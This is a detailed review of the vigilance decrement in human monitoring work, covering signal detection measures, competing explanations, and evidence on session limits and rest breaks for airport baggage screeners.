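# Rest breaks, task rotation and shift limits as countermeasures to the vigilance decrement

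## What declines when people watch for rare events, and how it is measured

Many jobs consist of watching a stream of mostly harmless items for the few that matter, such as a submarine on a radar screen or a weapon in an X-rayed bag. People who do this work tend to detect fewer targets, or respond to them more slowly, as a session goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Employers try to limit it with shorter sessions, rest breaks, task rotation and shift limits, and some workers take caffeine or stronger drugs. The same problem may affect people who approve or refuse a long series of actions proposed by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. A fall in detections can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another, so judging these measures requires knowing what declines during a watch.

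### The clock test and the size of the fall

During the Second World War, British radar observers patrolling the Bay of Biscay missed more of the blips that marked German submarines the longer they were on watch, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. According to the National Academies' review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he did so in the laboratory.

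In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people watched a 6-inch pointer move round a plain white face, one step each second. See (2014) reports in *Vigilance*, a review for Sandia National Laboratories, that an ordinary step covered 0.3 inch and that the pointer occasionally jumped 0.6 inch instead. These double jumps were the targets, and watchers pressed a key when they saw one. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, so at most about one movement in a hundred was a target. The longest watch lasted two hours.

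According to the National Academies, detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then more gradually until the end. A half-hour break after the first half-hour fully restored detection.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, examined how general this curve is, using 37 studies of simple visual signals published between 1950 and 1971. On average, detection dropped by about 10 percentage points, with half of the drop in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. Detection dropped far more than this in a considerable number of experiments, and less in about as many. The large drops came mostly from tasks that kept the eyes moving, and Teichner attributed the excess to tired eyes. He left one task out of the average, watching a continuously sweeping clock hand for occasional pauses, because its drops were so much larger.

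The 10-point figure is best read as an order of magnitude. Hardly any of the studies had measured detection when people were fresh, so Teichner took the best score from the first 30 minutes as the starting level. He also fitted the curves by eye. Starting from the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the loss, but many of the studies averaged detection over blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides part of an early fall. The timing of the decline also varies. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe a task in which most pictures stay on a screen for 800 milliseconds and the targets for 1,120, and detection drops within three minutes.

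Some researchers doubt that the curve applies to real work. A report by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, notes that the curve rests almost entirely on simple tasks. It cites an early critic, Elliott, who wrote that realistic simulations of radar and sonar search never produced a fall of this form. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, discuss Hancock's related argument that the decrement is largely a product of forcing people to keep watch in a laboratory. They answer that drivers of automated cars and military observers also get worse with time, but they also cite a study of mammogram reading in which the ability to spot signs of cancer did not fall. So a manager can't assume that a given job has a decrement of the textbook size, or any decrement. Hemmerich and colleagues add that the smooth average curve rarely fits individuals,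 so a session length chosen from the average will be too long for some watchers and needlessly short for others.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Mackworth's curve shows only the hit rate, which is the share of targets that a person reports. Explaining why the hit rate fell also requires the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items that the person wrongly reports as targets.

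Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, explains why. Each item gives the watcher some amount of evidence that it is a target. Perception is noisy, so harmless items produce a spread of values, and targets produce a second spread that lies higher but overlaps the first. The watcher reports a target whenever the evidence passes a threshold, the criterion. A strict criterion means few false alarms and many misses. Sensitivity is how well the person tells targets from harmless items whatever the criterion, and its usual measure, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two spreads in standard deviations. If both spreads are normal curves of equal width,

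d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into the matching position on a standard normal curve. A person who can't tell the two kinds of item apart has a d′ of 0.

A watcher with a d′ of 2 might start a session with 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms, then drop to 69 percent hits an hour later. If the watcher sees as well as before but now demands more evidence, false alarms also drop, to 7 percent. If the criterion is unchanged but d′ has fallen to 1.5, false alarms stay at 16 percent. The hit rate falls by 15 points in both cases, so counting only hits cannot distinguish them.

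Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963 that the person may also stop looking. Someone who daydreams, dozes or glances away makes no reports in that time, correct or false. If the watcher in the example does this for 18 percent of the session and otherwise performs as at the start, hits again come to 69 percent, while false alarms fall to 13 percent. The formula then gives a d′ of 1.6 and a somewhat stricter criterion, although neither changed while the person was looking. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) warn against mistaking such lapses for changes in d′ or the criterion.

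| What has changed | Hits | False alarms | d′ from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of session) | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Stricter criterion | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Lower sensitivity | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Not looking 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 |

### Which cause dominates

Researchers have disagreed about whether sensitivity (d′) declines during a watch since they first applied signal detection theory to vigilance. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers grow more cautious with time but become no worse at telling signals from non-signals. In the same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch a clock hand that occasionally paused, and found that d′ fell. According to Klein and Feltmate, growing caution was the favored explanation through the 1970s. Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 newer applications and consistently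 found that the criterion became stricter over time. A fall in d′ was unlikely in typical tasks and was about 20 percent where it did occur.

Whether sensitivity falls seemed to depend on event rate, the number of items to judge per minute. Parasuraman argued in 1979 that it falls only when the event rate is fast and the person must compare each item with a standard held in memory. In one experiment, people heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, while others listened for a tone slightly louder than the usual one, whose loudness they had to remember. Hits and false alarms declined in all four conditions, as they would with a stricter criterion, but d′ fell only in the loudness task at 30 sounds a minute. The National Academies chapter adds that a fast pace harms detection even when researchers hold the proportion of targets constant.

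A larger survey contradicted this rule. In 1995, See and co-workers pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority, with an average effect size of 0.71, including many tasks outside Parasuraman's combination. The effect of pace depended on the task. When people judged physical differences against memory, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to 1.0 at the fastest. When they judged letters, digits or other symbols with everything needed for the judgement in view, it rose from near zero to 0.5. In the other two types of task, losses were slightly smaller at a faster pace. Slowing the work is therefore reasonable to try, but it may not help in every job.

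Thomson and colleagues then criticized the measurements themselves. People in most vigilance experiments make almost no false alarms, so the false-alarm rate has little room to fall. Suppose a task is easier, with a d′ of 3, and a person starts with 75 percent hits and 1 percent false alarms, or three false alarms in 300 harmless items. If the criterion tightens by half a standard deviation, hits drop to 57 percent and the expected number of false alarms drops below one. If d′ drops to 2.5 instead, hits also drop to 57 percent, but the three false alarms remain. The difference between three false alarms and one is too small to detect in one session, so increased caution can be mistaken for a decline in perception.

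To test this, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words for four-legged creatures. For one group they mixed in lures, the names of creatures without four legs, which provoked more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they pooled all responses. When they analysed only targets and lures, the criterion still tightened but sensitivity no longer fell. Skinner and Giesbrecht accept the argument and want researchers to use tasks that yield more false alarms. The task they favour, with the 800-millisecond pictures, also produces few false alarms as currently run. They suggest raising the number through instructions, rewards or a higher share of targets, but say no one has yet reported doing so.

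Klein and Feltmate agree that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact, but deny that it always is. In their own data the loss was small. A′ (an alternative to d′ that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination) fell from 0.905 to 0.886 over a session. Even this drop may not reflect lost sensitivity, since simulations they describe show A′ falling when only the criterion has moved. Newer analyses estimate lapses separately by fitting a curve to responses at several signal strengths. The first of these found strong evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. When researchers applied the method to a large data set that had seemed to show falling sensitivity, the evidence pointed to lapses instead. Hemmerich and colleagues report that only the changes in criterion and lapses have held up in the follow-up studies.

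Growing caution is the best-established part of the decrement so far, and lapses of attention may well explain much of the rest. A true loss of sensitivity is most plausible when items appear quickly and the watcher must compare them from memory, but its size in those tasks is uncertain.

One possible reason the criterion tightens is that people start out expecting too many signals. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, points out that training usually packs many signals into a short time, so new operators expect far more targets than the job contains and then adjust their reporting downwards. She also describes a "vicious circle" in which a cautious watcher misses weak signals, concludes that signals are rarer than they are, and becomes more cautious still. If this is what happens, telling watchers what they missed should help even without rest breaks.

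### Three accounts of the cause

The resource account treats watching as hard work that draws on a limited pool of attention. On this account, misses accumulate because continuous monitoring drains the pool without letting it refill. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) describes this as the predominant view. Hemmerich and colleagues cite supporting experiments in which heavier demands made the decrement steeper and sleep loss made it worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) adds findings that accuracy falls faster when the task also loads spatial working memory. If the account is right, rest should restore detection, and a longer rest should restore more until the pool is full. Changing tasks should help only to the extent that the new task draws on a different resource. A slower pace should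 help because each minute uses less of the pool. One of Mackworth's own results is harder to explain this way. Some of his watchers received a telephone message after an hour urging them to do better, and Shalev reports that they improved sharply. They had not rested, so some of the resource was still available.

According to the underload account, by contrast, performance declines because the work is too dull. Monotony leads people to respond mechanically or let their minds wander, so they miss targets. Supporters can cite studies in which people performed worse on an undemanding task than on a dual task, reported more off-task thoughts as a session went on, and detected more targets when researchers made the task more engaging. On this view, a break works by interrupting the monotony, so a short one might help as much as a long one. Rotation to a livelier task should help at least as much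 as rest, and slowing the flow of items should worsen performance because it leaves people with even less to do. Gawron, however, quotes Warm, Dember and Hancock, who call underload a myth and describe vigilance tasks as draining and frustrating.

In the dynamic-allocation account, which Thomson and colleagues call resource control, attentional resources are limited but do not run out. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, the mind drifts by default towards thoughts unrelated to the task, keeping resources on the task takes executive control, and that control weakens over time. Off-task thought does no harm as long as the task leaves capacity to spare. In the related opportunity-cost model, people weigh, mostly without awareness, the benefits of continuing against what else they could be doing. On these accounts,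 even short breaks should help by renewing control or the willingness to use it. Changing tasks should have much the same effect if the new task is worth the person's attention. A slower pace should help when judgements are hard, because it leaves spare capacity for mind-wandering, but make little difference when they are easy. There is little evidence so far. Hemmerich and colleagues report a small correlation between the loss of vigilance and the loss of executive control, and one study in which control did not decline.

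None of the three accounts has clearly prevailed. Some experiments found a marked decrement under low and high mental load but not under moderate load. This pattern would reconcile the first two accounts, but Hemmerich and colleagues note that it does not always replicate. Klein and Feltmate expect several mechanisms to operate at once, in proportions that vary by task. The accounts disagree most about pace and rotation, so theory offers schedulers little guidance on either, and trials in the job itself matter more.

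### Planted test items

Such trials need a hit rate, which can rarely be measured in real work because real targets may turn up only once a month or once a year, and nobody knows how many were missed. The usual solution is to plant known targets in the normal flow of work and count how many the watcher reports. At airports this is called threat image projection, in which the X-ray system shows the screener a bag with an artificial picture of a weapon or bomb in it. False alarms are easier to count because someone normally checks the items a watcher reports.

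The weakness of planted items is that they change behaviour by raising prevalence, the share of all items that are targets. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they see just as well. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun varied prevalence between 2 and 36 percent. Both hits and false alarms increased with prevalence.

Signal detection theory shows why a sensible watcher would behave this way. Write β for the likelihood ratio at which a person should start to report a target, that is, how many times likelier the evidence must be under "target" than under "harmless". Gawron gives the best value as

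β = [P(harmless) ÷ P(target)] × [(value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)].

Suppose that one item in a hundred is a real target, that d′ is 2, and that a miss matters so much more than a false alarm that the best β is 1. This gives the 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms of the earlier example. Adding one test item for every real target halves the odds against a target, which also halves the best β. A watcher who adjusts fully will then score 91 percent hits and 26 percent false alarms. The measured hit rate is therefore 91 percent, although the same person would catch only 84 percent of targets without the test. A real watcher may adjust less than this, but the test will still overstate the hit rate.

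The effect can also persist after the planting stops. The National Academies chapter cites several studies in which people who started with frequent signals later performed better than others, whether signals in the later test were frequent or rare. A week without planted items is therefore a poor baseline if it follows a week with many. Gawron cautions that false signals resemble crying wolf and may give operators a wrong idea of the system's state. Planted items also measure detection only of the targets someone thought to plant.

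These faults matter less when comparing schedules. If targets are planted at the same rate before and after a break, or under an old roster and a new one, the inflation affects both hit rates and the difference between them is still informative. The absolute hit rate does not apply to the same job without planted targets.

### The restored share

Countermeasures differ in what they start from. A break that adds 5 points to the hit rate has done well if the session had cost 6 points and poorly if it had cost 30. The restored share puts such results on one scale:

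restored share = (hit rate after − hit rate before) ÷ (hit rate at the start − hit rate before).

"Before" and "after" refer to the countermeasure, and "the start" refers to the beginning of the session. Suppose a watcher scores 84 percent at the start, 69 percent just before a break and 79 percent after it. The break has restored 10 of the 15 points lost, a share of 0.67. The share is 0 if the countermeasure restores nothing and 1 if it restores the whole loss. It can also fall below 0, or exceed 1, for instance when practice lifts a person above their starting level. The share is undefined if there was no loss.

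This measure is unreliable for a single person. With 20 planted items in each period, each item changes the hit rate by 5 points. If the true rate is 84 percent, the measured rate has a standard error of about 8 points, more than half of the whole loss in the example. Pooling results from many people or sessions reduces the problem. A comparison group that continues without the break is just as necessary, because Teichner found data sets in which detection dropped and then recovered during the same watch.

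The same formula works for d′, A′ and response times. For response times the minus signs cancel, so a watcher who slows from 400 to 480 milliseconds and returns to 420 has a restored share of 0.75. The choice of score can change the result from full recovery to none. When the watcher's d′ fell from 2 to 1.5, hits dropped to 69 percent and false alarms stayed at 16 percent. After a break and a reprimand from the supervisor, hits are back at 84 percent, but false alarms have risen to 31 percent. The restored share is 1 for hits but 0 for d′, because the watcher is reporting events more often without distinguishing real ones from false ones any better.

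Response times need similar care. Many studies of sleep loss use the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person presses a key as soon as a counter appears on a screen, usually for ten minutes or less. Researchers count responses slower than half a second as lapses. Every signal calls for the same key press, so the person never has to tell targets from other items. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish the readiness to respond that this task measures from the ability to pick out a rare target among harmless items, and report that caffeine and exercise can affect the two differently. A restored share of 1 on the key-press task therefore does not prove that a watcher's ability to find targets has recovered.

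## Setting the length of a session

The simplest countermeasure to the vigilance decrement is to end the session before detection falls far. The most direct evidence on how long a session can last comes from airport security, where regulators have set a limit and researchers have tested working screeners in longer sessions.

### The European and American limits

In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (European Commission, 2015) requires that people who examine X-ray images of cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must spend at least 10 minutes away from images after each such period. The same limit applies to hold baggage and cargo. The consolidated text of January 2023 (European Commission, 2023) keeps the original wording, and neither *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (European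 Commission, 2025) nor *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (European Commission, 2026) changes it.

The rule is looser than its usual short form, "20 minutes on, 10 minutes off". The word "normally" allows exceptions, and screeners may spend the 10 minutes searching bags by hand instead of resting. The 20-minute limit also applies only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow, so a screener at a quiet checkpoint may stay at the screen for longer. The limit does not otherwise depend on the event rate, so a screener may judge 60 images in 20 minutes at 3 a minute, or 160 at 8 a minute.

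Nobody seems to have derived the 20-minute figure from baggage screening. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, report that it is believed to come from laboratory research on vigilance, but their only source is an airport security expert who told them so in March 2019. The explanation is plausible because the drop comes early in Teichner's average curve.

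The origin of the American limit is equally obscure. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports that officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, work at the X-ray screen for 30 minutes at a time, with about an hour between sessions. The researchers, at the government's Sandia National Laboratories, could not establish where the 30 minutes came from, though people who were asked often cited the vigilance literature. Slides with the same title (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2019) still give 30 minutes as the standard.

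The two practices differ more in the time between sessions than in the length of the sessions. An American officer on this pattern spends about a third of the time viewing images, while a European screener may spend two-thirds. Anyone who copies a session limit from another workplace should therefore also copy the time between sessions, or treat the resulting schedule as untested.

Shorter sessions require more staff. With 20-minute sessions and 10-minute gaps between them, keeping one screen in use all day takes 1.5 people. With 40-minute sessions and the same gaps, it takes 1.25. At a checkpoint, screeners can do other useful work during the gaps. But many airports are moving image review to quiet rooms away from the passengers, where screeners lose time walking back and forth, so these airports have the strongest reason to want longer sessions.

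### How screening differs from watching a clock hand

Speed and colleagues doubt that vigilance research is the right basis for a limit on screening. In the studies that See and co-workers pooled in 1995, no signal lasted longer than 1.5 seconds, so someone who glanced away could miss it entirely. Such brief lapses of attention may account for much of the decrement in laboratory tasks. They do less harm in screening, because an X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener decides, and American officers can stop the belt or run it backwards.

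The work is also interrupted more often than a laboratory watch. Officers ask colleagues for advice, order bag searches and wait for passengers to clear the end of the belt. Craig noted in a 1985 review that inspectors in industry often look continuously for only 5 to 15 minutes before something interrupts them.

In studies of other inspection jobs, detection did not always fall over time. Observers who searched for weeds from aircraft got worse over several hours, but people who tested for flaws with eddy currents for four hours, at their own pace, did not. Speed and colleagues report similarly mixed results for baggage screening, where detection fell within 10 to 15 minutes in some studies, more slowly in others and not at all in still others.

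When screeners' performance does change during a session, they tend to decide faster, find fewer threats and raise fewer false alarms, whereas people in a standard vigilance task tend to respond more slowly as time passes. The change in screeners looks more like a stricter criterion for reporting a threat, or a less thorough search, than a declining ability to recognise weapons.

### An hour or more in the laboratory

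Ghylin and colleagues (2007) had professional screeners work through four one-hour blocks in a laboratory. Hits, false alarms and response times were lower in the later hours than in the first, but sensitivity, measured as A′, did not fall. The researchers compared whole hours and reported nothing about changes within them, so their results can't guide a choice between 20- and 40-minute sessions.

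"Why stop after 20 minutes?" (2020) addressed the European rule directly with an experiment, which Buser (2023) describes in detail in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. Seventy-one professional screeners examined cabin baggage images for 60 minutes. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked without breaks. Each person did the test twice, three to five weeks apart, once with threats in one in eight images and once with threats in half.

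The images came in 12 blocks, and the test moved to the next block every five minutes. The researchers scored only the first 24 images of each block, which everyone had time to finish, so they judged fast and slow workers on the same images.

Breaks made no difference to hits, false alarms, sensitivity or the criterion. Sensitivity did not fall over the hour in either group, and it rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because people were still warming up or learning the test. Screeners without breaks reported more distress, but the two groups did not differ in worry or task engagement.

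The screeners' criterion shifted during the first 20 minutes and then held steady. It became stricter when threats were rare and more lenient when they were common. The screeners had been told how common threats would be, but they adjusted only after experiencing it. The breaks in this experiment did not reverse the adjustment. Part of the early decline in other studies may be the same adjustment to rare targets, and if so, a shorter session would do little to prevent it.

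This result is weaker evidence for hour-long sessions than it appears. If one in eight of the scored images contained a threat, each person was shown only about 12 scored threats in every 20 minutes of the rare-threat test. With so few threats and about 35 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points. Even the rare-threat test had far more threats than a real checkpoint, and nobody was in danger if a screener missed one. A person who tolerates the distress of one unbroken hour also might not tolerate it every working day.

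Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) compared break schedules for novices doing an hour of simulated screening. After every 20 minutes, some took 10 minutes off and some took 5, while a third group took breaks whenever they wished. Detection was the same under all three schedules, and the researchers concluded that airports could let screeners choose their own breaks. Everyone could take breaks, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can do without them.

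A larger American experiment could fill some of these gaps. Speed and colleagues had about 200 TSA officers from six airports examine up to 1,000 images over two hours without a break, with threats in a tenth of the images. They recorded hits, false alarms, decision times and eye movements in 10-minute slices, short enough to show when a decline begins. They presented the method in November 2019 but could not share the results at that time.

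### Planted test items at working airports

Two field studies, unlike the laboratory experiments, tested whether time on task matters more when images arrive quickly. They measured the hit rate with planted test items.

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed sessions of up to 30 minutes at an international airport and found no overall effect of time on task. When they split the sessions at the median event rate of 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate held steady in the slower sessions but, according to Buser and colleagues, fell in the faster ones from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30.

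On these figures, the share of missed threats more than doubles in half an hour, and most of the increase comes after the 20-minute European limit. This is the best evidence for that limit, but it is uncertain because Buser elsewhere gives the fall in detection in the same study as only 2 percentage points. Meuter and Lacherez also had no record of false alarms, so nobody can tell whether the screeners had become more cautious or less able to spot threats.

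Buser and colleagues ran the longest test of extended sessions. For 18 weeks, screeners at another international airport reviewed cabin baggage from a room near the checkpoint. The researchers assigned the screeners randomly to two groups and later excluded those who had completed fewer than eight sessions. That left 22 people who could work for up to 60 minutes and 19 who followed the 20-minute rule. The national aviation authorities allowed the trial on the condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped at once if security was at risk.

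After discarding the first two weeks, the researchers had 2,376 sessions and 436,512 images. The extended sessions averaged 34.7 minutes and the ordinary ones 20.8. Over whole sessions, the two groups did not differ statistically significantly in hit rate (85.5 percent with extended sessions and 85.7 percent without), the share of bags sent for a manual search (11.3 and 12.0 percent) or the average time per image (3.6 and 3.8 seconds).

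Within the extended sessions, screeners decided a little faster and rejected slightly fewer bags as time went on, whatever the event rate. Hits did not reliably decline overall, but they fell when the event rate was high. The table gives rough estimates of the size of this effect, calculated from the published odds ratios. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation before and after the average time on task, and the low and high event rates are one standard deviation below and above that airport's average.

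| Event rate | Hit rate early in the session | Hit rate late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 81% |

All three rows start at the same level, so a fast flow did little harm at first. The damage came from combining a fast flow with a long session. The two-point drop at the average rate could be chance, but the confidence interval also allows a drop of between three and four points. "No overall loss" therefore means that any loss was too small for this study to detect. (The article's running text prints the interaction with a plus sign, but its odds ratio of 0.869 corresponds to a fall at high event rates, as the authors conclude.)

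This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that screeners miss threats because they are bored, since boredom should do most harm when few images arrive. Depleted attention could explain why hits fell at high event rates, but not why screeners worked faster. Buser and colleagues favour Rubinstein's (2020) proposal that searchers save effort as demands increase by deciding sooner and reporting fewer targets. They could not confirm it, because they knew how many bags screeners rejected but not how many of those were harmless.

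### The case for 30 to 40 minutes

Buser and colleagues conclude that airports might extend sessions to 30 or 40 minutes, provided that trials in other remote rooms and then at checkpoints give similar results. They base this on the stable hit rate and on what screeners did and preferred. Screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes averaged about 35 minutes per session. In a survey, 15 members of the extended group said that, on average, screening became difficult after 39 minutes and 32 minutes was ideal. The extended group reported higher engagement than the controls and no more distress.

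The main weakness of this evidence is that screeners could end a session early if they felt tired or could not concentrate. Those who did contributed no data for the later minutes, so the later data came disproportionately from people who still felt fresh. Suppose ten screeners all start with a hit rate of 88 percent, and by minute 40 five of them would have dropped to 76 percent while the others would not have changed. If the five who tire leave at minute 30, the recorded hit rate at minute 40 is 88 percent, but in a compulsory 40-minute session it would be 82 percent.

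It is unclear how often this happened. Screeners gave a reason for stopping early in 436 of the 1,170 extended sessions, and the reason was their own, not an outside demand, in only 129 of these. They probably ended many of the other 734 sessions early without writing down why, because the average would have been well above 35 minutes if all 734 had run for an hour.

Screeners also did not reliably stop when stopping would have helped most. Hits fell at high event rates, but among the 129 sessions that screeners ended for their own reasons, those with a higher event rate were no shorter. They were slightly longer, though not significantly. A screener's own sense of when to stop may therefore give little protection at high event rates, so the right to stop early is better used as an addition to a fixed limit than as a replacement for it.

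The planted items may also have helped to keep detection up. They appeared in about one in 45 images, far more often than real weapons do, and the system told screeners immediately when an image had contained one. Both features counter people's tendency to become more cautious about reporting a target when they rarely see one. Screeners also rejected about one bag in nine, so they often had something to report. Detection might be worse over a 40-minute session in a job with no planted items, no feedback and only one rejection in a thousand.

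The study has other limits. The screeners sat in a quiet room, away from the noise of the checkpoint, which may have been restful in itself. The study also covered only one airport and did not measure eye strain.

In the study by Buser and colleagues, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hits as time on task, event rate, date and time of day combined. Based on the published variance, a screener one standard deviation below average would find about 77 percent of planted items, and one the same distance above average about 92 percent. This 15-point gap is about two and a half times the six-point fall shown in the table for a high event rate.

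For an airport with a fixed budget, this is a good reason to spend on selection and training before changing the roster. Long sessions may still do harm, since a weak screener and a strong one may both lose six points. An employer can also shorten sessions much sooner than it can replace half the staff.

The studies support a maximum session of 30 to 40 minutes when items arrive at a low or average rate, people are allowed to stop sooner, and planted items with feedback are in use. They do not support requiring everyone to work for 40 minutes. Both field studies found a decline at high event rates. Only one gives figures for particular minutes, and most of the decline it found was between minutes 20 and 30.

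### Choosing a limit from the event rate

A manager applying these findings first has to decide what counts as a high event rate. 5.4 images a minute is only the median at the airport that Meuter and Lacherez studied. Buser and colleagues found no reliable decline in extended sessions, although their totals imply an average of about seven images a minute. Bags, equipment and staff differ between airports, so a threshold from one may be wrong for another.

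The number of items is no safer a basis for setting session length. In the study by Meuter and Lacherez, detection fell in sessions with at least 5.4 images a minute, a rate at which a screener judges 162 images in half an hour. A 35-minute session at seven images a minute contains 245, yet the evidence for such sessions shows no clear loss. A limit on items per session would automatically shorten sessions when work speeds up, but no airport study has tested one.

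The share of each minute that the work fills may be a more useful measure than the number of items. At seven images a minute and 3.6 seconds per image, a screener spends about 25 seconds of every minute deciding and the rest waiting. If each item took 20 seconds to judge, three would fill the whole minute. Researchers have not tested this measure as a basis for session limits, but using it would at least avoid treating three difficult items a minute as a light load because three X-ray images would be.

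The limits below are a reasonable starting point until a workplace has its own data. They are an untested judgement based on the two field studies.

| Event rate | Starting limit for a session |
|---|---|
| Low or average for the site, with some slack between items | 30 to 40 minutes, with the right to stop sooner |
| High for the site, or little slack between items | 20 minutes |
| Not yet measured | 20 minutes |

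At the airport in the 18-week trial, only 15 percent of images arrived when the event rate was high, so a stricter limit for busy periods would affect a small part of the day. Buser and colleagues expect that avoiding high event rates there would improve the overall hit rate only slightly, because they were uncommon. A site that is busy all day would have more to gain. A supervisor could also lower the event rate for each person by opening a second screen when the flow speeds up.

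The number of extra misses in a longer session depends on the average hit rate over the whole session, and the rate in the final minute exaggerates the loss. The following estimates use the steeper figures from Meuter and Lacherez, and assume that the hit rate falls in a straight line between them and that each gap between sessions restores detection fully. A 20-minute session then averages 93 percent, and a 30-minute session just under 92 percent, or about 12 more misses per thousand threats. If the decline continued at the same pace for another 10 minutes, which nobody has measured, a 40-minute session would average 90 percent. Whether the saving in staff justifies the extra misses depends on how much harm a miss does. It may well justify missing some scratched bottles on a production line, but may not justify missing a bomb in a suitcase.

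A trial at the site gives better figures than any of these. The manager should assign the session lengths, because letting workers choose when to stop hides fatigue, and should keep the rate of planted items the same throughout. The manager should also record the event rate, hits and false alarms, to compare early and late hit rates separately for busy and quiet sessions.

A standard calculation gives about 270 planted items in the early period and 270 in the late one for such a trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 94 to 87 percent. Ten minutes of screening at eight images a minute, with one planted item in every 45 images, yields fewer than two planted items. The trial would therefore need about 150 busy sessions, which a team could complete in a few weeks. Detecting a fall from 94 to 92 percent would take about 2,500 items in each period and more than 1,400 sessions,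 which is more than the extended group completed in the whole 18-week study. These figures are minimums because the calculation assumes that planted items are independent, even when the same person sees many of them.

The same data can guide limits for individuals, but only after enough planted items have accumulated. Buser analysed four years of records from one airport and found that about 100 items per person gave a score reliable enough for an initial sort into stronger and weaker screeners. Collecting that many takes roughly 11 hours at the screen at seven images a minute. Measuring how quickly one person's performance declines takes much longer, because the items have to be divided between the early and late minutes of a session.

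## Choosing the length, timing and content of a rest break

The estimates for shorter sessions assumed that every gap between sessions fully restores detection. A rest break can come close to this on simple watching tasks, but it is much less clear how short the break can be and how long its benefit lasts once work resumes.

### Three early schedules

Mackworth tried the most generous schedule. According to Shalev, some of his watchers spent two half-hours at the clock with a half-hour break between them. They recovered completely (a restored share of about 1), while those who watched for one or two hours without stopping did not recover. This schedule is expensive because it takes two people to staff one post, and the result doesn't show whether a ten-minute break would have worked as well.

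Psychologists working for the US Army tested a ten-minute rest break. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes experiments in which National Guard trainees sat alone in soundproof booths and watched a ring of 20 lamps. The lamps lit one after another, each for about a tenth of a second, and the trainees pressed a button when a lamp failed to light. The light went round 12 times a minute, so 240 lamps were due to light every minute. In one experiment 24 lamps an hour failed, or one in 600, and in another six an hour failed, or one in 2,400.

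In each experiment, 20 trainees watched for 90 minutes without a pause, and another 20 left the booth for 10 minutes after the first half-hour and again after the second. At both signal rates, detection stayed high and almost constant among the trainees who took breaks but dropped markedly among the others, so the restored share must have been close to 1. The result with rare signals is less precise because each person had only three signals to detect per half-hour. Bergum and Lehr analysed only correct detections and response times, so the breaks may have affected the criterion rather than sensitivity.

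The third schedule used far less rest, with pauses of 30 seconds every five minutes. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Jenkins (1958) in which people watched a clock-like dial for double steps and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without pauses, they detected fewer double steps and responded more slowly to the light as time went on. The pauses markedly reduced both effects.

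The table shows what each schedule would cost if an employer repeated it all day and kept the post staffed throughout.

| Schedule | Time spent resting | People per post | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth: 30 minutes on, 30 off | 50% | 2.0 | Full recovery |
| Bergum and Lehr: 30 minutes on, 10 off | 25% | 1.33 | Almost no decline over three sessions |
| Jenkins: 5 minutes on, 30 seconds off | 9% | 1.1 | Much smaller decline |

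Jenkins's schedule seems to give the most benefit for the break time it uses, but it only suits work that can be paused. A person working through a queue can stop for half a minute without a replacement. A radar operator would need someone to take over the screen, and that person would be of little use in so short a time.

### How long the break should be

Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues (2022), in *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, divide breaks into long breaks (30 to 60 minutes, usually for a meal), short breaks (3 to 10 minutes) and micro-breaks (less than 3 minutes). They choose not to calculate an average effect because the tasks and measures differ too much between experiments, and they conclude that fundamental questions still cannot be answered from the existing research.

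Schumann and colleagues report that even the shortest pause usually improves performance on speeded tests, such as mental arithmetic, in which a person answers one item after another as quickly as possible. After as little as five minutes of unbroken work, people doing these tests begin to stall for a moment on single items, and a pause may clear whatever causes this. The same pause may not help in watchkeeping, where the person waits to detect a rare target. Detection tasks also produce few responses per minute, so an experiment on them needs many more people or hours to show the effect of a break.

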